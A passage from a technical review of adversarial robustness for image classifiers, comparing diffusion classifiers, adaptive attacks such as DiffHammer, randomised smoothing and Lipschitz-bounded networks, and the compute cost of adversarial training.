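| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 attacks | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| SBGC | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT | 95.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
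| RDC (both parts) | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

On clean images, the diffusion classifier is about as accurate as the three earlier generative classifiers in the table (JEM, SBGC and HybViT), but it is far more robust. SBGC also uses a diffusion-type model, but it computes the likelihood by numerical integration instead of by averaging prediction errors. It is slightly more accurate than the diffusion classifier on clean images but has no robustness.

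Averaging over noise may make the classifier robust. A small change to an image hardly alters the range of noisy copies it can produce, which limits how quickly the average error can change. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) later turned this argument into a proof, though only for very small changes. The argument also fits the gap in robustness between the two norms, since the ℓ∞ budget allows changes about three and a half times as long as the ℓ2 budget.

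The 75.67% comes from a faster version of RDC that scores all the classes at once. The ordinary version, which scores one class at a time, reached 80.07% accuracy under attack. Both figures were measured on 512 images and have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the faster version is level with the 73.71% and 75.28% that adversarially trained networks reached later in 2024.

The other datasets give weaker support. On CIFAR-100, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy, compared with 42.67% for an adversarially trained network, but the test used only 128 images. The plain diffusion classifier scored 39.06%, slightly above its CIFAR-10 result, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. That could be chance, or the attack may have worked less well. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, RDC kept 58.40% at 4/255, compared with 56.64% for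 the best adversarially trained network. With 256 images, that difference is well within sampling error.

### A perfect score that used the answers

Chen and colleagues also worked out what a diffusion model would predict if it had the lowest possible error on a given set of images. For each class, this "optimal" model takes a weighted average of the differences between the input and the stored photographs x_i of that class:

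score_y = −E[ a_t / (1 − a_t) · ‖Σ_i s_i (x − x_i)‖² ].

The weights s_i add up to one and are largest for the photographs closest to the noisy input, so the classifier picks the class whose photographs lie nearest. It had 100% robust accuracy against AutoAttack under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that accurate density estimates make a classifier robust.

But the stored photographs included the test images. An attack at 8/255 moves an image at most 1.74 from its original, which is stored with the correct label. If the nearest photograph of any other class is 6 away, the squared distances are about 3 and 36, so the attack cannot succeed. The same model fitted only to the training images would be a kind of nearest-neighbour matching on raw pixels, which classifies CIFAR-10 poorly even without an attack. Real diffusion models are useful because they generalise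 beyond their training images, and the perfect score doesn't measure how robustly they do so.

### How well did the attacks work?

The 35.94% for the diffusion classifier alone is the more believable of the ℓ∞ results, because AutoAttack could compute its gradients directly and these hardly varied between runs (cosine similarity 98.48%). Chen and colleagues also ran an accidental control when they trained the faster network with the usual cross-entropy loss instead of noise prediction. It reached 82.48% clean accuracy but 0% under attack. Their attacks could therefore break a classifier with this structure, which suggests that learning to remove noise provides some real robustness.

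Likelihood maximisation is harder to test. Its output already depends on a gradient, so an attacker who wants the exact gradient of the whole defence needs second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to do this only for a version with one round instead of five. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA, a difference of two images, and they concluded that BPDA was good enough. However, an approximation that works for one round may not work for five, because each round starts from the output of the last.

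They also tried two other adaptive attacks. The first searched for adversarial examples that the diffusion model already considers probable, so that likelihood maximisation would leave them unchanged. It added the model's prediction error to the attack's loss with a weight of 0, 1 or 10, and counted as successful if any of the three weights worked. Accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under the simpler attack. The second tried to give the image the same class scores as a photograph from a different class. It left accuracy at 90.04%, slightly above the 89.85% on clean images. Combining it with AutoAttack's usual losses gave 86.72%, again a much weaker attack than those losses alone. These results show that the attacks converged badly, so they provide little evidence about the defence's robustness.

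The standard preprocessing step uses one random noise level per round. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues also test a slower version that averages the gradient over all noise levels. This version follows the same direction on average but with less randomness, so it should raise the likelihood more reliably. In front of an ordinary network, however, it kept only 2.34% accuracy, compared with 71.68% for the random version. They argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's loss and makes the classifier more robust, but the randomness may instead have hidden adversarial examples from the attack.

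### The attack on likelihood maximisation

A stronger attack on the same combination favours the second explanation. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), started from a problem with averaging gradients over random runs. When different runs need different changes to the image, the average direction may fool none of them. Their attack therefore looks for a weakness that many runs share:

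1. Run the preprocessing ten times, and record the loss and its gradient at each preprocessed image.
2. Estimate which single change would fool the most runs, and give a high weight to the runs it would fool.
3. Average the gradients using these weights.
4. Send the result back through one representative run to get a gradient for the original image. This costs about a tenth as much as going back through all ten.
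5. Mix this with the previous direction and take an attack step.

They used 512 CIFAR-10 images to attack a defence that applies likelihood maximisation and then a large ordinary network, and classified each attacked image ten times. Every attack in the table averages over random runs in some way.

| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Average accuracy | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.77% | 74.61% |
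| BPDA | 55.27% | 27.54% |
| AutoAttack | 32.56% | 17.97% |
| PGD | 17.99% | 9.38% |
| DiffHammer | 16.15% | 8.01% |

The first row shows how random the step is. Even without an attack, accuracy is about 13 percentage points lower if an image must be classified correctly in all ten runs rather than on average. More importantly, ordinary PGD did nearly as well as DiffHammer once it had the gradient through the preprocessing. When Wang and colleagues removed only this gradient from their own attack, accuracy rose by 41.29 points, to about 57%. The main flaw in the original test was therefore its use of BPDA, which treated likelihood maximisation as if it did nothing, and most of the 71.68% did not reflect real robustness.

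No single standard attack is a safe substitute, though. At 4/255 on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, PGD left the same defence at 55.31%, while BPDA reduced it to 28.28% and DiffHammer to 26.25%. Likelihood maximisation didn't help networks that were already robust. Adding it in front of an adversarially trained network lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 56.48%.

These experiments did not include the full RDC, and nobody appears to have published an equally strong attack on it. The diffusion classifier does seem to add some robustness. With the less random preprocessing that left an ordinary network at 2.34% accuracy, RDC kept 73.24%, so randomness can't explain its whole score. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary network behind DiffPure with the diffusion classifier, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. But the RDC result relies on BPDA, and the DiffPure comparison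 also used a weak test, since their own stronger attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 44.53%.

RDC's true accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere below 75.67%. Since preprocessing accounts for about 40 points of that figure, and attacking with a proper gradient removed most of its benefit elsewhere, RDC probably does worse than the best adversarially trained networks. The missing experiment is PGD with averaged exact gradients through all five rounds and the diffusion classifier. Du and colleagues' method of recomputing steps to save memory might make it feasible.

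### Attacks the defence never trained on

RDC's other claimed advantage is that it should resist every kind of attack about equally well, because it wasn't trained on any of them. Adversarial training often makes a classifier robust to one kind of attack but not another. Suppose a classifier can tell two classes apart either by one pixel that differs by 0.2 or by a hundred pixels that each differ by 0.1. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.2 to change the single pixel but only 0.1 to change the hundred, so training on ℓ∞ attacks favours the single pixel. The resulting classifier fails against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5, who can easily change one pixel by 0.2 but would need a budget of 1 to change all hundred by 0.1.

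Geometric changes differ even more from the network's training examples. StAdv keeps the picture's colours but takes each pixel's value from a slightly shifted position, with neighbouring pixels shifted by similar amounts. If a dark area with a value of 0.2 meets a light one at 0.8, a half-pixel shift can change a value on the edge by 0.3. That is almost ten times the ℓ∞ budget, although the picture looks nearly the same. In the table, the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks falls to about 5% or less under StAdv. Perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel's value changes, reached 39.65%, but its clean accuracy was only 75.59%.

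The StAdv attack hardly worked, so RDC's 89.45% accuracy against it is weak evidence of robustness. The plain diffusion classifier's accuracy was the same with and without StAdv, so 100 steps of a white-box attack caused no errors on the 479 images it had classified correctly. StAdv caused only two errors for each of the defences that use likelihood maximisation, whereas the ℓ2 attack caused 85 for the plain classifier. Any real classifier gets some images only narrowly right, and a working attack should make it misclassify at least a few of them.

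StAdv reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 12.89%, so it can work against a defence that uses a diffusion model. But it balances the classifier's loss against a penalty for uneven pixel shifts, and if the diffusion classifier's scores differ very little, the penalty may dominate and leave the image almost unchanged. A simple check would be to allow larger distortions until accuracy falls, as it eventually must if the attack works. Chen and colleagues do not report this check, so the StAdv column is not good evidence that RDC is robust.

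In the ℓ2 tests, which are easier to interpret, the diffusion classifier kept 76.95% accuracy without preprocessing, seven points more than the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. But the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks did better than the diffusion classifier under both norms, by about eight points in ℓ2 and 17 in ℓ∞, and also had higher clean accuracy. The claim that diffusion classifiers handle different threats better therefore depends on preprocessing by likelihood maximisation and on the doubtful StAdv test.

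Training without attacked images doesn't guarantee general protection. *TARO* reports that DiffBreak's low-frequency attack reduced both a one-step diffusion purifier and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither purifier had been trained on any attack. The low-frequency attack changes broad, smooth patterns that a denoiser tends to keep.

### Later diffusion classifiers

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tests Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, as a classifier. It reports 89.44% clean accuracy, 50.17% under FGSM and 42.30% under 40-step PGD with ε = 0.05, while the ordinary networks in its comparison fell to zero under PGD. This agrees with the finding that diffusion classifiers have some robustness of their own, though AutoAttack might well lower its accuracy under attack. The paper then improves the classifier by training it on attacked images, which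 is a form of adversarial training.

The most direct successor, *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2025), does not use Bayes' rule. It assigns each class a random image-sized pattern that is orthogonal to all the others. A small diffusion model learns to turn any photograph into its class's pattern in four steps, and the classifier picks the class whose pattern is closest to the result. An extra loss term pushes the output away from the nearest wrong pattern. The model does not count as a generative classifier because it never estimates how probable the photograph is, but it needs no attacked images and is small enough to test on every CIFAR image.

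| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 59.4% |
| FGSM | 83.6% | 42.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 84.8% | 33.4% |
| AutoAttack | 59.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.5% | 24.0% |

The CIFAR-10 column has several warning signs of masked gradients. FGSM, a single-step attack, lowered accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD. BPDA, which uses approximate gradients, left 82.97% accuracy, while PGD with averaged gradients left 84.70%. Accuracy also hardly fell as the budget grew. At 20/255, the model beat an adversarially trained Wide ResNet by 69.64 points, so its own accuracy was at least 69.64%. The classifier's robust accuracy is at most 59.9%, although Mei and colleagues emphasise the results above 80%, and an attack designed for its four-step process might lower it further. The classifier does worse than an adversarially trained ResNet-18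 on CIFAR-100, and on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, by 13.48% to 16.91% under AutoAttack.

No diffusion classifier appears to have a published result under a strong adaptive attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In their follow-up on provable robustness, Chen and colleagues cut the computation a diffusion classifier needs on ImageNet by a factor of about 1,000, but they used the classifier to prove robustness guarantees, not to measure accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues report accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but they use a diffusion model only to improve adversarial training.

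## What robustness can be proved without adversarial training?

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit. On CIFAR-10, a method without adversarial training has reached a certified accuracy of about 71% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy is far lower at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

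A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate for the wrong answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A classifier that calls every image a cat has an unlimited certified radius, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every perturbation budget. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy together with clean accuracy.

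### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give a certificate to any classifier, here called the base classifier. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with the base classifier, and count the votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or no answer if the top two are too close.

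Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the same for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

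The formula comes from the worst case, the base classifier that is easiest to attack. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the attacker gains most if the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If 90% of the copies fall on the cat side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. The attacker must move the image that far before half the copies fall on the other side. Any other base classifier with the same vote is at least as hard to attack. The proof depends only on the network's votes, so masked gradients can't invalidate it.

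The guarantee applies to one image at a time and to ℓ2 distance. It is also not quite certain. Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the software counts the votes in a large sample and calculates a value that pA very probably exceeds. It usually sets pB to 1 − pA, which can only make the radius smaller. The standard test, as *RRISE* (2026) describes it, allows an error rate of 0.001. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses. The sample size also limits the radius, so with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.80.

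More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images so that it could still recognise them, and certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 43% at 0.5. Hadi Salman and colleagues later trained the base classifier on adversarial examples, which raised these figures to 67.4% and 57.6%. Smoothing works without adversarial training, but early versions certified more images with it.

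### Removing the noise before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) puts a denoising network in front of the classifier instead of retraining it. This resembles purification, but the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single base classifier. A poor denoiser reduces the votes for the winning class and so shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

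Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the full-strength image, while a diffusion model expects an image that has also faded. They therefore multiply the noisy image by √a_t and choose the step t at which

(1 − a_t) / a_t = σ².

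Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and a_t is 0.5. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

Removing the noise in one step works better than the usual gradual process. Each gradual step adds fresh noise, and the model fills the gaps with convincing details that may belong to a different object. A single step gives a blurrier image that is closer to the original. Carlini and colleagues also found that training a model to remove many levels of noise improves its results at each level. At σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, but 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by one trained only on that noise level.

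With a vision transformer as the classifier, they certified 63.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, and 65.5% after fine-tuning the transformer on denoised images. The transformer had first been trained on a much larger dataset, but a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned still reached 63.8%. On 1,000 ImageNet images, existing models with no fine-tuning reached 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0.

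### A certificate for the diffusion classifier

The proof by Chen and colleagues that diffusion classifiers resist very small changes rests on a bound on the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a class probability can change per unit of change in the image. The top probability can fall at a rate of L while the runner-up rises at the same rate, so the answer is safe up to a distance of (pA − pB) / 2L. Here pA and pB are the classifier's own probabilities instead of shares of a vote. With their bound for L, the radius is

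R = √2 · T · (pA − pB) / [(√(2/π) + 2/√D) · Σ w_t/σ_t].

T is the number of noise levels, D the number of pixel values, σ_t the noise at level t, and w_t the weight of that level's error. Even a classifier that is certain (pA = 1, pB = 0) gets a radius of only 0.39. The cat picture in the earlier example, with 57.4% for "cat" and 34.8% for "dog", would get a radius of at most 0.09.

The average radius in practice was far smaller, at 0.0002. Dividing each weight by σ_t makes the levels with little noise dominate the sum. Chen and colleagues therefore gave no weight to levels with σ_t of 0.5 or less, which raised the average to 0.156, still less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget. They acknowledge that this change may make the classifier itself less robust, because it now uses only very noisy versions of the image.

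The bound is so loose because it assumes the probabilities change at the maximum rate along the attacker's whole path. Randomised smoothing has a tighter bound that depends on the vote at each image. As pA approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(pA) grows without limit, so a nearly unanimous vote can give a large radius.

### Classifying noisy images directly

Smoothing needs a base classifier that works on noisy images, while the original diffusion classifier expects clean ones. Chen and colleagues derived a new evidence lower bound for an image that already contains noise. Their best version, one of two "noised diffusion classifiers", handles each noisy copy as follows:

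1. Denoise the copy once without a class label, to estimate the clean image.
2. Add more noise to the copy, and denoise the result once under each class label.
3. Measure the squared distance between each of these images and the estimate from the first step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at many higher noise levels, and vote for the class with the lowest weighted total.

The vote over all the copies then gives a radius by the usual formula.

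| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| Smoothing, adversarially trained | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned Wide ResNet | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned transformer | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |

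The last row comes from a single diffusion model, with no extra data and 91.2% clean accuracy. All three figures use σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At the usual error rate, an image gets a radius of 0.75 only if the model assigns at most three of those copies to another class. Chen and colleagues tested 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The lead over the fine-tuned transformer could therefore be chance at a radius of 0.25, but it is more convincing at 0.5 and 0.75.

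The certified 70.7% is much firmer evidence than the attack results for diffusion classifiers because no attack can lower it, apart from sampling error and the small chance of a false certificate. An adversarially trained network kept 84.77% at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but a better attack could lower that figure. The certificate covers the vote over noisy copies, not the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

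The method also worked on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 54.4% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy at 0.5.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant needs no noise and no vote. If a change of length d can move the list of class scores by at most L · d, one evaluation of the network is enough to certify a radius of

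R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. If L = 1 and the top two scores are 3.1 and 2.7, the radius is 0.28.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is usually far too high. If each of 30 layers can stretch a change by up to 1.5 times, the bound is about 190,000. Without a useful bound, a large gap between scores is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, which disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

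Designers therefore try to keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. Orthogonal matrices help because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Some methods penalise weights that are not orthogonal, and others calculate an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them in a way that keeps them orthogonal, regularly correcting small numerical errors. It combines information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features by one position, which also preserves length. Standard attention layers are unsuitable because their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit.

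The network must also learn large gaps between scores, or its certificates will be valid but tiny. A simple loss for a target radius ε is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − gap),

where the gap is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. This penalises every image that the network doesn't yet classify correctly with a certificate of at least ε. The formula already accounts for the worst case, so training needs no attacked images. LipNeXt uses a more elaborate loss based on the same idea.

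Hu and colleagues report some of the highest figures for this kind of network. The radii are ℓ2 lengths, although papers often write them as 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which look like ℓ∞ budgets.

| LipNeXt, largest version | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

LipNeXt's training data included extra images generated by a diffusion model, none of them adversarially perturbed. Without those images, a LipNeXt network half the size had 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing certifies more images at larger radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' smoothing method reached 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Unlike smoothing's certificates, however, LipNeXt's have no built-in chance of error.

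These guarantees depend on correct software. A common method for finding a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method. The auditors built a model that the code certified on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if that figure were correct. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout the process.

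### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Comparing these certificates with the usual attack results requires converting from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all D pixel values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√D. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius guarantees robustness within an ℓ∞ budget about 55.4 times smaller.

| CIFAR-10 result | ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget |
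|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 81.7% | 0.14 | 0.6/255 |
| LipNeXt, 55.8% | 0.42 | 1.9/255 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, 82.2% | 0.25 | 1.2/255 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, 70.7% | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, 54.5% | 0.75 | 3.5/255 |
| Needed for the usual ℓ∞ budget | 1.74 | 8/255 |

The 70.7% is therefore not comparable with the 73.71% that an adversarially trained network achieves under attack at 8/255. The same ℓ2 radius gives a smaller ℓ∞ guarantee on larger images. On full-size ImageNet pictures, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of one brightness level, and covering the usual budget of 4/255 would need a radius of about 6.1. Conversely, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, because the whole change might fall on one pixel value.

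Adding more noise would not close the gap on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1, a radius of 1.74 requires about 96% of the votes. But the noise is as large as the whole brightness range, and Carlini and colleagues' transformer classifies only 49.5% of unaltered images correctly without fine-tuning.

A network may be more robust in ℓ∞ than the conversion guarantees. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested this on BRONet, another Lipschitz-bounded network. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, which guarantees the same accuracy at about 1.9/255 in ℓ∞. An attack at 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 68.8%, so its true robust accuracy near that budget is between 42.5% and 68.8%. An attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%, so the network is weak at the larger budget.

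### Certificates for ℓ∞, and who uses adversarial training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves ℓ∞ robustness directly. It replaces each pixel value with the range that the attacker can reach, then calculates the possible range of every number in the network. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a layer that computes 2a − 3b gives a result between −0.1 and 0.9. The image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The ranges widen from layer to layer because the method ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Training on these worst-case scores needs no attacks, but it restricts the network severely. In the comparison published with BRONet, IBP had 35.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and only 48.9% clean accuracy.

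Many newer ℓ∞ methods use adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts from a loss that combines a network's scores on attacked images with its interval bounds. Also training the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher significantly improves the balance between clean and certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also trains its certified network with a teacher. For vision transformers, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* found that adversarial training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points at a radius of 0.05 and 10.7 at 0.10.

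At small ℓ∞ budgets, smoothing can compete with these methods. STAPS, which uses attacks in training, certifies 62.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. The noised diffusion classifier certifies 70.7% at the slightly larger budget of 2.3/255, by the conversion above. Its guarantee is probabilistic and it needs far more computation, but the result shows that adversarial training isn't necessary for a strong certificate at this scale.

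LipNeXt and BRONet are the clearest recent successes without adversarial training. Two methods from 2026 also have strong reported results, but their guarantees need closer examination. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features from a pretrained encoder, which makes their method a generative classifier. They can calculate exactly how far the features can move before the predicted class changes. A guarantee for the image also needs a sound bound on how much the encoder can magnify a change in its input. The method avoids adversarial training only if the encoder was trained without it.

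*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up smoothing by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a radius based on an approximation is a proof only if the method also bounds the approximation's error. Ordinary smoothing needs no such bound, or any knowledge of the network's inner workings, because it counts the network's actual predictions on noisy inputs.

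## How much training do these defences save?

Training without attacks takes roughly six to eleven times less computation per update. Some claimed savings range from 100 to 1,000 times, but they come from comparing small networks or short training runs with the largest adversarially trained models. Some of these claims also rely on robustness results that stronger attacks later disproved.

### What an attack adds to each update

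An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which runs a batch of images through the network, and one backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. An attack with k steps adds a forward and a backward pass for every step. Adversarial training therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eleven times as much for the usual ten steps. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 30 times, which Zhao and colleagues repeat. By this rule, that range corresponds to attacks of 2 to 29 steps.

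The rule slightly overestimates the compute needed. A full backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass. Half of that work carries the gradient back through the layers, and the other half computes the gradients of the weights, which an attack doesn't need. If a forward pass takes one unit of work, an ordinary update takes three and an attack step takes two, so the ratio for k attack steps is (2k + 3)/3, or about 7.7 for ten steps. The TRADES loss adds three units for training on the clean copy of each image and one for computing the clean prediction that the attack tries to change. The total is then 27 units instead of three, which agrees with the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues give for their recipe.

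In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) timed adversarial training of a small network on MNIST. An epoch took about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 seconds for each attack step. The table shows these times as multiples of ordinary training time.

| Attack steps | k + 1 rule | (2k + 3)/3 | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
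| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

Fewer steps are common on large images. Huang and colleagues use ten steps on the CIFAR datasets but three on ImageNet, where the k + 1 rule gives a factor of four.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues also introduced "free" adversarial training, which generates the attack with almost no extra computation. The method trains on each batch several times in a row, and each time it uses the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation to the pixels. If it repeats each batch eight times and makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset, the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

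"Fast" adversarial training, which Eric Wong and colleagues published in 2020, uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point, together with a learning rate that rises and then falls. With k = 1, it takes at most about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high because the network has learned to mask its gradients from that attack. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1 on the clean image, trails by 0.5 when the attack has used half its budget, and leads by 1 again at the full budget. A single full-length step produces an image the network classifies correctly, so training doesn't correct the error at half the budget, but PGD stops halfway and reaches it.

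Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed in 2020 that training can prevent this by penalising

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)),

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is small when the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed region, which is when a single step is reliable. It uses up some of the saving, because training now has to differentiate a gradient.

Johnson and Rim avoid pixel gradients altogether. Their network uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. For each layer ℓ, they take the difference between the values after and before this step, and pass it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out. The result, φ_ℓ, estimates how much that layer's ReLUs change the final scores. Training then minimises

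L(f(x), y) + λ Σ_ℓ L(f(x) + γφ_ℓ, ŷ),

where ŷ is the network's current prediction and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The second term penalises the network if these changes to the scores would alter its answer. Johnson and Rim call this adversarial training, but the network never sees an attacked image.

| Training on MNIST | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy, 2% change | Accuracy, 15% change |
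|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 98.63% | 17.54% |
| Johnson and Rim | 12.7 | 98.97% | 60.33% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 13.4 | 98.96% | 72.53% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 110.5 | 99.02% | 76.03% |

Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack, and the size of each change is its ℓ2 length as a percentage of the image's. Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 40-step training for small changes in less than an eighth of the time. But even the ordinary network keeps 98.63% accuracy at 2%, so there is little to defend against. Three-step PGD training takes about 5% longer per epoch than their method and is 12 points more accurate at 15%. It is interesting that training can do without pixel gradients, but the method saves hardly any time over training with a short PGD attack. Johnson and Rim also picked their network from 25 training runs by its validation accuracy, and the time per epoch doesn't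 include the other 24 runs.

Getting more from each update can also shorten training. Huang and colleagues add a training signal that pulls the classifier's features towards those of a diffusion model, which increases training time by about 4% on the CIFAR sets. With one million synthetic images, a network trained with this signal for 400 epochs reached 64.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 63.96% of one trained without it for 800 epochs, so the signal nearly halves the training time needed for the same robustness.

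### Why the leading models cost so much

While these methods reduced the computation needed for each update, the leading models moved to bigger networks and far more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different synthetic images and processed 500 million images in total, as many as in 10,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

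They found that the training cost of their networks closely follows

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D,

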